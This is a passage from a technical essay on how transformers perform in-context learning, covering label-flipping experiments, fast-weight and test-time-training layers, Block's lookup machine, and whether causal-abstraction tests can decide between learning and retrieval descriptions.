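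Two interventions support this explanation. Slowing down the learning of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold. The architecture stayed the same, so the change must come from the speed of learning. Giving the model the identity of the chain that produced each sequence made memorising faster and raised the threshold about tenfold.

The upper threshold seems to depend on how many chains the model can store. The memorising predictor has the lower training loss, so a model with enough room eventually moves towards it and overfits, becoming worse on new chains. The time this takes increases steeply with K. Extrapolating to the K at which the time becomes infinite gives the estimate of 7,000, and a second method gives about 5,000. In the reduced model, the main limit was the last feed-forward part, which turns task vectors into probabilities. Removing one hidden layer from it lowered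 the threshold by a factor of ten.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe the change from generalising to memorising with a single formula. They studied linear regression, a classification task, and a task in which the model estimates the contents of an urn from the balls drawn so far. In their account, the model's prediction is a mixture of the memorising and the generalising predictor. The share of the memorising one is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

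η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

Here N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. ΔC is a penalty for its greater complexity. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data, so a longer list of tasks counts as more complex. The constants α and γ are fitted, as is a third, β, which determines how strongly complexity counts.

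Early in training, N is small and the penalty is larger than the first term, so the model generalises. As N grows, the first term exceeds the penalty and the model starts to memorise. The switch happens when N^(1−α) = ΔC/(γΔL). If α were 0.5, doubling the right-hand side would quadruple the N at which the switch happens. Adding tasks increases the penalty and can also reduce ΔL by making the two predictors more alike.

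The formula predicted the models' outputs very well with only three fitted constants. Its average R² for regression was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit. It also captured how wider feed-forward parts made the models memorise more. But Wurgaft and colleagues fitted and tested it on sequences from the training tasks, and it describes the outputs rather than the circuits that produce them.

They also dispute Raventós and colleagues' claim that models trained on enough tasks only move closer to the generalising predictor. In the urn task, even models with very varied training drifted slowly towards memorising. Raventós and colleagues saw no such drift in regression, even after training small models for up to two million steps. The drift may have been too slow to detect, or the two tasks may differ. Both results are consistent with Gibson and colleagues' upper threshold, since a model should drift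 only if it has room to store its training tasks.

Theoretical work finds the same sequence in other settings. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) analyses a model trained on documents generated from a set of topics. When topic diversity is above a threshold, the model learns the general solution first but eventually specialises in its training topics. The general solution lasts longer when there are more topics. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, the test loss rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

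The two groups also disagree about whether generalising is Bayesian. Raventós and colleagues say it isn't, because a Bayesian who knew the list of training rules would use only those rules. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it can be, if the learner starts with a preference for simpler predictors. The disagreement is mostly about which prior to assume, and it doesn't affect what either group observed.

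### Random labels in language models

Nobody has a list of the tasks in a language model's training text, so researchers can't choose a test task that is certain to be missing from it. Instead, they usually change the labels in the prompt. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave language models 16 examples of a task and replaced the correct labels with random ones. They tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion weights, each with two ways of scoring answers, on up to 26 datasets.

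Random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points, and the models still did better than with no examples. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered performance more, by 3 to 16 points in most cases. Replacing the label words with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points with the ordinary scoring method. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly show what kind of text the input will be, which labels are possible, and how to format the answer.

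This looks like recall, but the model identifies the task from different evidence than in regression. In Raventós and colleagues' experiments, the model can identify the rule only from how the inputs are paired with labels. When a prompt contains film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative", the model can identify the task even if every label is wrong.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that random labels do affect a model's predictions. They measured the probability the model gives to the correct label, which can change a lot even when its most likely answer stays the same. For LLaMA-2 with 70 billion weights, random labels reduced the average log likelihood on all nine tasks. The reduction was 0.51 on SST-2, a set of film reviews, equivalent to multiplying a typical probability by about 0.6.

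Kossen and colleagues suggest several reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect. The earlier study measured only whether answers were right, used mostly small models, and usually stopped at 16 examples, but the effect grows with more examples. The models may also have been close to guessing on some tasks, even with correct labels.

They also created a task that no model could have learned in training, using private messages between two of the researchers. They asked LLaMA-2 to identify who wrote each message, and it did better than chance and improved with more examples. The model may have relied on general knowledge about writing style, but it had to learn from the prompt which style belonged to which person, so this is better evidence of learning than the random-label results.

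### Flipped and arbitrary labels

Researchers often call these two abilities task recognition and task learning, a distinction that *Beyond Prediction* (2026) traces to work from 2023. Flipped labels can help tell them apart. If the prompt labels every positive review "negative" and every negative review "positive", a model that recognises the task will give the usual answers, while one that learns from the examples will give the opposite ones. Random labels give the model no new rule to learn.

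Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran this test with 16 examples per class. Measured against the true labels, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%, so the model mostly followed the prompt. Small models hardly changed their answers, and the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell only to about chance.

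The researchers also replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar", so that a model had to learn from the prompt what each label meant. Larger models again did much better. Fine-tuning on instructions made Google's PaLM models better at learning unrelated labels but worse at following flipped ones. With all labels flipped, an ordinary PaLM model's accuracy fell to as low as 31%, while the instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance. A model that fails to follow flipped labels may therefore have learned the new assignment but still be influenced by what the label words normally mean.

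Later results suggest that size isn't a strict limit. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights and concluded that they cannot flip their labels. Its main measure, the "semantic override rate", was zero, but it would be zero for any model because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible.

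His other measurements are more informative. With no examples, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct labelled 90.4% of the SST-2 reviews correctly. With eight flipped examples, this fell to 47.4%, and the other 52.6% of its answers followed the flipped labels. The examples had a large effect, but not enough to reverse the model's answers consistently. Eight examples may be too few. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a language model came to follow flipped labels in a financial sentiment task, but needed many more examples than to adopt a persona.

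*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) finds that even models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights get better at flipped tasks with more examples. Some of these models use little or no attention, though the models with attention improve the most. But improvement is a lower standard than full reversal, because a model that gives the usual answers starts with a very low score on flipped labels.

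In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao (2026) traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion weights classify sentences with arbitrary labels. Heads in the upper layers compare the class of the test sentence with the classes of the context examples, then copy the labels of the matching examples. Gao calls this a "gated associative lookup". The same components appear across one family of models, from 0.6 to 8 billion weights.

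In this circuit, the model represents what a sentence is about or whether it is favourable, as it learned to do in training, and looks up in the prompt which label goes with each class. When the labels are ordinary words for the classes, their usual meaning also affects the answer, through parts of the model outside the circuit. Other components, which Gao calls brakes, reduce this influence, and they reduce it more in the models that follow flipped labels better.

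## Does the model keep the examples or a learned summary of them?

The circuit that Gao traced copies labels from the prompt, so the labels must still be in memory when the test sentence arrives. A model that had already fitted a weight vector to the examples wouldn't need them. We can't distinguish these models by their predictions, because the primal form, which uses the weight vector, and the dual form, which uses the stored examples, agree on every input. But we can look at what the model holds in memory after it has processed the examples.

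### A growing store or a fixed matrix

In an ordinary transformer, every attention head keeps each token's key and value for as long as the text continues. Because the softmax kernel corresponds to infinitely many features, no matrix of fixed size can replace these stored keys and values for every prompt.

Linear attention can run without the list. It needs only the sum of the products vᵢkᵢᵀ, and a layer can build that sum one token at a time:

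Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, with output Wₜqₜ

After each update, the layer can discard the key and the value. In the toy problem with examples (1, 0) → 2 and (1, 1) → 3, W starts at (0, 0), becomes (2, 0) after the first example and (5, 3) after the second. Applying W to the test input (1, 2) gives 11, or 5.5 after halving, as before, with neither example still in memory.

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, trace this recurrence to Schmidhuber's work in the early 1990s. A network's ordinary weights are called slow because they stay fixed after training. Schmidhuber used a network with slow weights to change the weights of a second network, now known as fast weights, during the processing of a sequence. For each input, the slow network produced two vectors, now called the key and the value, and added their product to the fast weight matrix.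 Older associative memories also stored patterns as sums of products, but their designers supplied the patterns, whereas the slow network learned what to write by gradient descent.

In the learning description, the implicit weights, like fast weights, exist only during the forward pass. Fast weights are an actual array of numbers that a programmer can print out, whereas the implicit weights of an ordinary transformer are so far a hypothesis about what its internal states contain.

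The two kinds of memory differ in size. If a head's keys and values have 128 entries each, the matrix has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries, however long the text is. The store of keys and values grows by 256 numbers per token, so it reaches the same size at 64 tokens and is 32 times as large at 2,048. The matrix therefore saves memory only when the text is longer than 64 tokens.

### What a fixed summary can hold

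For linear regression, a summary of fixed size can be as good as the examples. Least squares and ridge regression use the examples only through XᵀX and Xᵀy. In the toy problem, these are the matrix [2 1; 1 1] and the vector (5, 3), and from them we can compute the ridge weights for any penalty λ. When each input has 20 entries, XᵀX and Xᵀy together contain 230 distinct numbers, while 40 examples contain 840. So a transformer that does well on the regression problems of Garg and colleagues may be using only this summary when it answers, not the individual examples.

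A list of unrelated pairs, such as names and telephone numbers, is different because it has no rule to extract. Schlag and colleagues point out that the keys must be perpendicular to each other for a matrix to return each stored value exactly. The toy problem's keys aren't perpendicular, so querying the matrix (5, 3) with the first key, (1, 0), gives 5 instead of 2 because the second example's value also contributes to the answer. At most d keys with d entries can be mutually perpendicular, so a matrix for such keys can hold at most d arbitrary pairs without errors.

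Schlag and colleagues confirmed this limit in 2021. They trained models to read a sequence of random key-value pairs, followed by one of the keys, and to return the matching value. The keys had 64 entries, and the number of pairs ranged from 20 to 600. Plain linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs. Three variants that first expanded the keys to 128, 256 or 384 entries began to fail at roughly the same numbers of pairs. Softmax attention did better than all of them, although it had difficulty converging fully in training beyond 500 pairs.

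A softmax transformer can therefore keep hundreds of separate items and find the right one. It is still unclear what it does with a regression prompt, because it could keep every key and value and also compute a summary that makes most of them unnecessary.

### Looking for fitted weights inside a transformer

Akyürek and colleagues looked for such a summary in 2022 using probes, which are small models trained to recover a chosen quantity from another model's internal states. They froze a transformer trained on regression problems with 4 entries per input, then probed it for the least-squares weight vector and the moment vector Xᵀy, which both gradient descent and ridge regression use early in the calculation.

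Each probe used the states of one layer after a fixed number of examples. It took a weighted average of the states at all positions, using learned weights that were the same for every prompt. A linear layer or a small neural network then computed the probe's estimate from this average.

The probes could read the moment vector from around layer 7 and the fitted weights from around layer 12, but neither at the input layer. Textbook methods would compute them in the same order. The neural-network probe did better than the linear one, so the model doesn't store these quantities as plainly as the hand-built constructions do. With up to four examples, the probes relied mostly on the state of the latest label token. With more examples, they drew about equally on the later label tokens.

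The position matters because the causal mask prevents a label token's state from depending on a test input that comes after it. If the fitted weights can be decoded from that state, the model has the information before the test input arrives, as the learning description requires.

The probe averages over positions before its nonlinear part, so it can't by itself multiply several labels by their own inputs when these are in separate tokens. The transformer must have combined information across tokens first, but it may not have computed the regression weights. Four examples consist of only 20 numbers, and a state with hundreds of entries has room for a scrambled copy of all of them. A probe that is itself a neural network could then do part of the regression.

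To check that the probes were not computing the moment vector themselves, Akyürek and colleagues trained a control transformer on problems where the hidden weights were always 1. Probes on this model did significantly worse at recovering the moment vector. The control is useful but rather weak, because when every hidden weight is 1, the model can predict the next label by adding up the entries of the input and does not need to retain anything about earlier labels. A stricter control would be a model trained on a task that requires the labels but not the weights.

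Even a perfect probe would not show that a model uses the weights it finds, since a model may contain a quantity that it never uses. Suppose a transformer predicts 4 in the toy problem by adding up kernel scores, with a dual coefficient of 1 for each example. The weights (2, 1) are the sum of the two example inputs, so a probe might well find them even though the model didn't use them to make the prediction. To test whether the model uses the weights, we would have to change its state so that the probe reads (3, 1) and see whether the prediction rises from 4 to 5. Akyürek and colleagues report no such intervention, and they call their probing evidence preliminary.

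Another measurement by Akyürek and colleagues suggests that the model does more than apply a stored weight vector. If it did only that, its predictions for a given prompt would be an exactly linear function of the test input. In 8-dimensional problems with fewer than 8 examples, the predictions were not exactly linear, though they became more linear as examples were added. The researchers conclude that the rules the model can use are not all linear.

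### Moving a summary from one prompt to another

Gibson and colleagues did intervene in this way by swapping task vectors in their small transformer, so we know that this model uses its summary.

A task vector, or function vector, is a single internal vector that makes a language model perform a task when inserted into a run with no examples in the prompt. This tests for a learned summary in a way that probes can't, because the model has no examples to look up during that run. We can also reuse the vector on new inputs, unlike Dherin and colleagues' exact update.

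But the vector may contain very little. To make a model translate French into English, it only has to identify the task, because the trained weights already contain the vocabulary. Depending on the training, Gibson and colleagues' task vectors could either identify a stored chain or describe a new one. A successful transplant therefore shows that the model uses a summary, but testing whether the model learned that summary from the prompt requires an unfamiliar rule.

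Arbitrary labels would be a good case for this test. If a prompt labels film reviews "foo" and "bar", the vector has to encode which label goes with which kind of review, as well as the task. Gao's circuit copies such labels from the examples, so if the model relies mainly on that circuit, it should perform badly when the vector is inserted into an empty prompt.

### Layers that fit a regression as they read

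Some newer architectures avoid the difficulty of probing, because their designers specify what the memory contains and how it changes. The simplest replaces linear attention's sum with the delta rule, an error-correcting rule that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960:

W ← W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ

The layer first computes Wk, the value that the matrix W currently returns for the new key k. It then corrects W using a fraction β of the difference between v and Wk. As *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) explains, v serves as the target, k as the input and β as the learning rate. The slow weights produce all three from the current token, so the model learns when to change the matrix a lot and when to leave it alone.

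This is gradient descent on one example at a time, so the result depends on the order of the examples. With β = 0.5, the toy problem's weights again go from (1, 0) to (2, 1).

Schlag and colleagues introduced the delta rule into linear transformers because a plain sum can't replace what it has stored. If the key (1, 0) first comes with the value 2 and later with 7, the sum returns 9 for that key, while the delta rule with β = 1 returns 7. When they trained models to return the latest value for each key, with 20 keys and 40 pairs, the sum failed and the delta rule did best. On Wikipedia articles, the delta rule also lowered the smaller model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, from 38.3 to 35.5. An ordinary transformer of the same size scored 34.1.

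Test-time training layers extend the idea from a matrix to a small neural network f with weights θ. For each token, the layer takes a gradient step on θ that moves f(k) closer to v, then outputs f(q). If f is linear and the loss is squared error, this is the delta rule again.

The delta rule corrects only the latest miss, so it can spoil what the matrix had learned from earlier tokens. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, describe a layer that refits all the tokens at every step. It maintains two running sums:

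G ← G + vkᵀ and H ← H + kkᵀ, with output G(H + Λ)⁻¹q

When Λ = λI, this is ridge regression on everything the layer has processed so far. H is the sum XᵀX and G is the sum Xᵀy in another notation, so the layer can find the best fit without storing any tokens. The full version also has gates that reduce the weight of old tokens and control the weight of new ones.

For comparison, here are all four updates on the toy problem, with β = 0.5 in the first two rows and no gates in the last:

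| Layer | One update | Weights after both examples | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | W ← W + βvkᵀ | (2.5, 1.5) | 5.5 |
| Delta rule | W ← W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ | (2, 1) | 4 |
| Test-time training, linear f, η = 0.25 | θ ← θ − η∇‖f(k) − v‖² | (2, 1) | 4 |
| Mesa layer, λ = 1 | G ← G + vkᵀ, H ← H + kkᵀ | (1.4, 0.8) | 3.0 |

The Mesa layer's prediction is low only because λ = 1 is a heavy penalty for two examples. With λ = 0.01 it predicts 3.99, and the order of the examples makes no difference.

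### One family of associative memories

We can derive all these layers by choosing a loss and a method for reducing it, an approach known as test-time regression or test-time training. The delta rule is one gradient step on the squared error for the latest token. Linear attention is one gradient step on the loss −vᵀWk, which von Oswald and Scherrer's group identify as the energy function of a Hopfield network, a classical model of associative memory. The Mesa layer minimises the squared error over the whole text, so it is the best linear associative memory by that measure. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* shows that other efficient alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba2 and RetNet, also amount to fast weights with a particular update rule.

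So the same layer is both a memory that associates keys with values and a regression from keys to values, though the two names don't always fit equally well. Linear attention is closer to storing than to fitting, because it adds each pair to the matrix regardless of what is already there. Its loss, −vᵀWk, has no minimum. For the toy problem's first example, the loss is −2w₁, which keeps falling as w₁ grows, even after the prediction has passed the correct label of 2. The delta rule and the Mesa layer are closer to fitting because they both respond to errors.

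The Mesa layer can also be written as a lookup. To save time, it solves for a corrected query, q* = (H + Λ)⁻¹q, instead of computing the fitted weights, and then applies linear attention with q* in place of q. In the toy problem with λ = 1, the test input (1, 2) becomes (0, 1). Its dot products with the two keys are 0 and 1, so the formula gives the first label no weight and returns the second, 3. Although this formula describes attention over the examples, the running model keeps only G and H in memory, whether the computation is written in primal or dual notation.

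### What a language model loses by summarising

Von Oswald and colleagues compared these layers in language models with 1 billion weights, trained on 50 billion tokens of text. The models shared the same overall design and saw the same data in the same order, and each had its own tuned learning rate, so the differences between them should come mainly from the layers.

Fitting more thoroughly helped a little with ordinary text. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles fell from 11.77 for gated linear attention to 11.73 for the delta rule, 11.58 for the delta rule with a forget gate and 11.49 for MesaNet. The recurrent models did better than the transformer near the beginning of a text, and MesaNet kept its advantage beyond 512 tokens, but the transformer was ahead later in the text.

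The gap was much wider on tasks that require finding a particular fact in the prompt. The transformer averaged 52.3%, MesaNet 41.8%, and the best of the other recurrent models 40.5%. Better fitting therefore recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost to the fixed memory. On tasks with many solved examples, MesaNet beat the transformer at unscrambling words (10.1% against 7.0% with 100 examples) but not at translation.

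These results fit the capacity argument. A summary is enough when a rule covers the examples, but storing the examples is better when the answer is one specific item. *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers* (2025) treats the two as complementary for this reason and combines a fast weight matrix with a key-value store in one model. A standard transformer has only the key-value store, but its deeper layers could put summaries in it.

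### Do test-time training layers learn at test time?

Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* that these layers neither memorise nor learn in the usual sense. They tested LaCT on language and on generating new views of a scene, and ViTTT on classifying images. Both update a small neural network as they process their input.

Their most striking result came from retraining the models from scratch with gradient ascent, so that every step made the inner loss worse. Performance hardly changed. LaCT's perplexity on text fell from 16.43 to 16.19 (lower is better), and ViTTT's accuracy rose from 79.3% to 79.6%. They argue that gradient ascent should break a layer that depends on fitting keys to values.

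But both models use an inner loss of the form −f(k)·v, which is proportional to v, so going uphill with the value v is the same as going downhill with −v. The matrix that produces the values is trained, so a retrained model can reverse its sign and undo the change. Liu and colleagues give much the same explanation. The experiment therefore can't show whether the layer stores key-value pairs, because the retrained model would store them just as before. Squared error would make a fairer test. On the toy problem, running the delta rule uphill predicts −7, and reversing the sign of the labels gives 7, not 4.

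Liu and colleagues also found that taking more inner steps than in training lowered the inner loss but made the models perform worse. They attribute this to the mismatch with training. The form of the loss may also matter, since a loss without a minimum can keep falling without the fit improving. By contrast, MesaNet minimises a squared error, and its predictions got worse with fewer solver steps than in training, especially late in the text. This is also a mismatch with training, so neither result is conclusive. MesaNet predicted equally well with an average of about 9 steps instead of 30 when its solver stopped as soon as it was accurate enough, which suggests that the quality of the fit matters more than the number of steps.

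In another test, they replaced the queries with the keys, and performance again stayed about the same. This is evidence against a simple picture in which attention matches each query to similar keys. But the replacement removes less information than it seems to, because a token's query and key are both computed from the same representation.

Their theorem covers any inner network whose last layer is linear and has no bias. After one gradient step, the output is

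φ′(q)(W + φ(k)ᵀg)

where φ is the part of the network before the last layer, φ′ is the same part after the update, and g is the error signal at the output, including the learning rate. This has the shape of linear attention, with φ′(q) as the query, φ(k) as the key and g as the value. (Liu and colleagues write vectors as rows, so the order of the products is reversed here.)

The theorem is correct, but its definition of "linear attention" is very broad. The delta rule also fits the formula, with β(v − Wk) as the value. In the toy problem, the second example's value is then 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1, which depends on the first example. In ordinary linear attention, the value depends only on the token itself. A layer whose values are the errors left over from earlier examples is learning by most definitions, even if it can be written as linear attention. Even ordinary linear attention takes one gradient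 step from zero, so rewriting a layer as linear attention doesn't prove that it isn't learning.

The ablations are more informative than the theorem. Liu and colleagues removed the extra components one by one until only standard linear attention remained. Perplexity rose from 16.43 to 16.80, and ViTTT's accuracy went from 79.3% to 79.5%. The language model with the best perplexity, 15.93, updated only the last layer of its inner network. So the elaborate inner training contributed little in these models, and some of it made the results worse. The fully reduced model keeps a matrix of fixed size, Schmidhuber's fast weight memory, and adds one product to it for each token.

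## What would make one description the right one?

Suppose one network adds up kernel scores, another fits weights with a gradient step, and both give the same answer to every possible prompt. There is still something to argue about only if the inner process matters. Ned Block gave the best-known argument that it does, using the example of a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies.

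### Block's machine

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) starts from the fact that English has finitely many words, so people can type only finitely many conversations in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every such conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, and who record the list on tape. The machine then works like this:

1. A judge types a sentence, A.
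2. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

The machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. He concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, a doctrine he calls psychologism. His argument excludes one kind of process but doesn't require any other in particular. He thinks it would be chauvinism, for example, to deny that imagined Martians are intelligent if they behave like us but process information quite differently.

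We can estimate the length of Block's tape for regression. The toy prompt (1, 0) → 2, (1, 1) → 3, (1, 2) → contains eight numbers. If each can take 100 values, there are 10¹⁶ prompts of this form. A prompt from Garg and colleagues' experiments, with 40 examples and 20 entries per input, contains 860 numbers, so the tape would need 10¹⁷²⁰ entries. Their model had 9.5 million weights. Block considers a similar figure, 10¹⁵⁰⁰, for an hour's conversation, and replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. Logical possibility is enough for an argument about the concept of intelligence, but we don't need to take his machine seriously as a hypothesis about a trained regression model.

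Retrieval from the context also differs from his kind of lookup, because the user wrote the prompt after training had ended. Some answers combine the two. When a model continues the French lesson with "dog", it must have stored the connection between *chien* and "dog" in training, and the examples only show that the user wants a translation.

Another of Block's examples is closer to copying. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves to the other. Nobody stored these moves in advance, but we still can't judge Jones's skill from them, because he only copies the other players. An induction head that completes A B … A with B copies from the prompt in much the same way. Kernel smoothing does somewhat more. In the toy problem, it produces 2.88, a number that appears nowhere in the prompt, by treating (1, 1) as more similar to the test input than (1, 0).

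Block expects that an intelligent machine would have general mechanisms for learning and problem solving, and that its intelligence would then be its own even though people had built it. Gradient steps and kernel sums are both general mechanisms that work on new data. His argument distinguishes answers stored in advance from answers computed on the spot, and under both descriptions of in-context learning, the model computes its answers on the spot. He admits that he can't say what kind of "richness" intelligent processing needs. Anyone who wants to infer from kernel regression that language models aren't intelligent has to specify it.

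### Sameness of output

Some philosophers reject Block's intuition. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar retells the story with a human body controlled by an Excel workbook. Each sheet lists the possible states of the body's senses, the movement that should follow each one, and the number of the sheet to open next. Pelczar argues that what a system believes or thinks is determined only by how its outputs depend on its inputs, not by the wiring in between. On this view, the workbook has the same beliefs as the brain it replaced.

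By this criterion, any description of in-context learning that gives the right outputs is right. If a kernel sum and a gradient step agree on all prompts, there is no further question of which is correct. The best argument for this view is that no observation of the model's predictions could favour one description over the other, so a dispute between them looks like one about notation. People who accept both descriptions can appeal to this criterion. Irie and colleagues, for example, count two systems as equivalent when their outputs agree, and they recommend the dual form because it is useful, without calling the primal form wrong.

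But even Pelczar allows that two brains with the same beliefs may be in very different internal states. His claim is about what makes something a belief, so someone who accepts it can still ask how a particular network arrives at its predictions. Engineers ask that question whenever they want to repair a system or make it faster.

The criterion also requires agreement on all inputs, which no experiment can check. Garg and colleagues' model agreed closely with least squares until they tripled the size of the inputs. For a trained model, "same output" always means the same output on the prompts that someone has tried, and two descriptions that agree on those prompts may disagree on others.

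### Marr's levels

David Marr, who studied vision, proposed that we can explain an information-processing system at three levels. A cash register makes a simple illustration. It computes sums, it does so by adding digits from right to left and carrying, and it uses gears or a chip to carry out those steps. In-context regression has the same three levels:

| Level | Question | In-context regression |
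|---|---|---|
| Computation | What function does the system compute, and why that one? | The prediction with the lowest expected error |
| Algorithm | What steps does it take, and on what representations? | Gradient steps, Newton's iteration, or comparing and summing |
| Implementation | What carries out the steps? | Attention heads, feed-forward parts and the hardware beneath them |

The case for using these levels is that some seemingly rival descriptions are answers to different questions. The Bayesian description is the clearest example. Akyürek and colleagues explain that the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is E[y | x, D], the average of the possible labels y for the test input x, weighted by their probability given x and the context examples D. A model that reaches the lowest possible training loss must predict this average, whatever method it uses to compute it. People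 who prefer a Bayesian description therefore don't have to choose between retrieval and learning. Akyürek and colleagues cite a 2021 paper in which Xie and colleagues explain in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference.

The Bayesian description also explains why the best-fitting ridge penalty changes with the noise in the training problems, which the other two leave open. But it applies only to models that are good enough. When Akyürek and colleagues made their models shallower or narrower, the predictions moved away from the Bayesian ones, and they concluded that in-context learning doesn't always produce predictions with the least possible risk. To explain what a small model does instead, we need to know which steps it has the capacity to carry out.

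Researchers don't agree on which claims belong to which level. Akyürek and colleagues write that they explain in-context learning at the computational level by identifying the kind of algorithm the model implements, although the algorithm belongs one level down in Marr's scheme. They reserve the algorithmic level for their probing experiments, which look for intermediate quantities the model computes.

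Their usage is understandable, because they identified the algorithm by comparing predictions, which are evidence about a function. The names of the methods are also ambiguous. "Ridge regression" can mean the weights that minimise a penalised error, however they are found, or a particular routine for finding them. "One step of gradient descent" sounds like a routine, but it also defines a function, since it determines a prediction for every prompt. A claim that a transformer performs gradient descent could therefore be about the routine or the function, and matching predictions support only the claim about the function.

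Marr's levels can't settle the main dispute, though. The primal and dual forms of a gradient step compute the same function, so they are equivalent at the computational level, and both are proposals about the algorithmic level. Choosing between them requires a way to test claims about the algorithm.

### Changing a quantity inside the network

Researchers who study the mechanisms of neural networks have such a test. It comes from a theory known as causal abstraction, and the idea is that an algorithm describes a network correctly if changing the algorithm's intermediate quantities inside the network has the effects that the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, set out the version that Geiger and colleagues developed:

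1. Write the proposed algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones.
2. Choose an alignment map, which translates a hidden state of the network into values of these variables and back again.
3. Run the network on one prompt, but replace the part of its state that stands for one variable with the value from another prompt.
4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm, and check whether the two outputs agree.

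The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which they agree. A score of 1 means the network responds to every tested change as if it computed the proposed variables.

The toy problem shows how this can distinguish two descriptions with the same outputs. Prompt A is the usual one, with labels 2 and 3, and prompt B has the same inputs but labels 4 and 5. One gradient step gives the implicit weights (2.5, 1.5) for A and (4.5, 2.5) for B, which predict 5.5 and 9.5 respectively.

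In the learning description, the variables are the two weights. If we run prompt A but take the first weight from prompt B, the weights become (4.5, 1.5) and the prediction should be 7.5. In the retrieval description, the variables are the contributions of the two examples, which are 1 and 4.5 in prompt A and 2 and 7.5 in prompt B. If we run prompt A but take the first contribution from prompt B, the prediction should be 2 + 4.5 = 6.5. Both descriptions give the same prediction for every unaltered prompt, but they differ on which variables an experimenter will find inside the network to change.

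A layer that keeps a running matrix contains the weights, so we can replace one directly. An ordinary attention layer contains the contributions instead. By this criterion, the right description depends on the order of multiplication, which a programmer could reverse without affecting the output. Some people will therefore call the criterion too fine-grained, but it does give the dispute a definite answer. It also avoids the weakness of probes, which can find a quantity that the network never uses.

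### More than one explanation passes

Two results from 2025 limit what this test can establish. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation would pass the standard tests. They trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

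They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR correctly by themselves. They found 85, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates, or 45,543 in all. Then they started from only two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

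Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

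Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two explanations, so their count of 45,543 for a tiny network doesn't mean that it runs that many different algorithms. The counts also don't prove anything about transformers, which the team didn't test, but they reasonably argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, since several circuits can be equally small.

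Sutter and colleagues prove a more general result about the alignment map. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is.
- Different inputs lead to different states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one state that would produce it.
- The network has enough room to place the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
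- The network performs the task correctly.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that performs the task can be perfectly aligned with the network. That is, each layer has some invertible map under which the network and the algorithm give the same output after any of their internal values are replaced with ones that other inputs could have produced. Unless the map is restricted, the causal test can't rule out any algorithm with the right outputs.

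Because of its condition on outputs, the theorem doesn't let us describe a layer that predicts 5.5 as ridge regression, which predicts 3.0. But it does mean that the test can't distinguish between algorithms that agree on every input, which is what we wanted to use it for. Strictly, the theorem covers networks that choose the most probable of several outputs, so applying it to regression requires some rounding.

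The test goes wrong in the toy problem because an ordinary attention layer can pass it for weights that the layer never computes. The layer stores the labels y₁ and y₂, but we can define w₁ = ½(y₁ + y₂) and w₂ = ½y₂, which gives (2.5, 1.5) for prompt A, and use these formulas as our alignment map. Under this map, we raise w₁ to 4.5 and leave w₂ alone by storing the labels 6 and 3. The layer then outputs ½(6 × 1 + 3 × 3) = 7.5, which is the output we would expect under the learning description if we had changed the weight itself.

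This map works only for the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1). A map for all prompts would have to multiply each label by its input and add the results, which is the gradient step. The experimenter's map would then do the learning that the experiment was supposed to find in the network.

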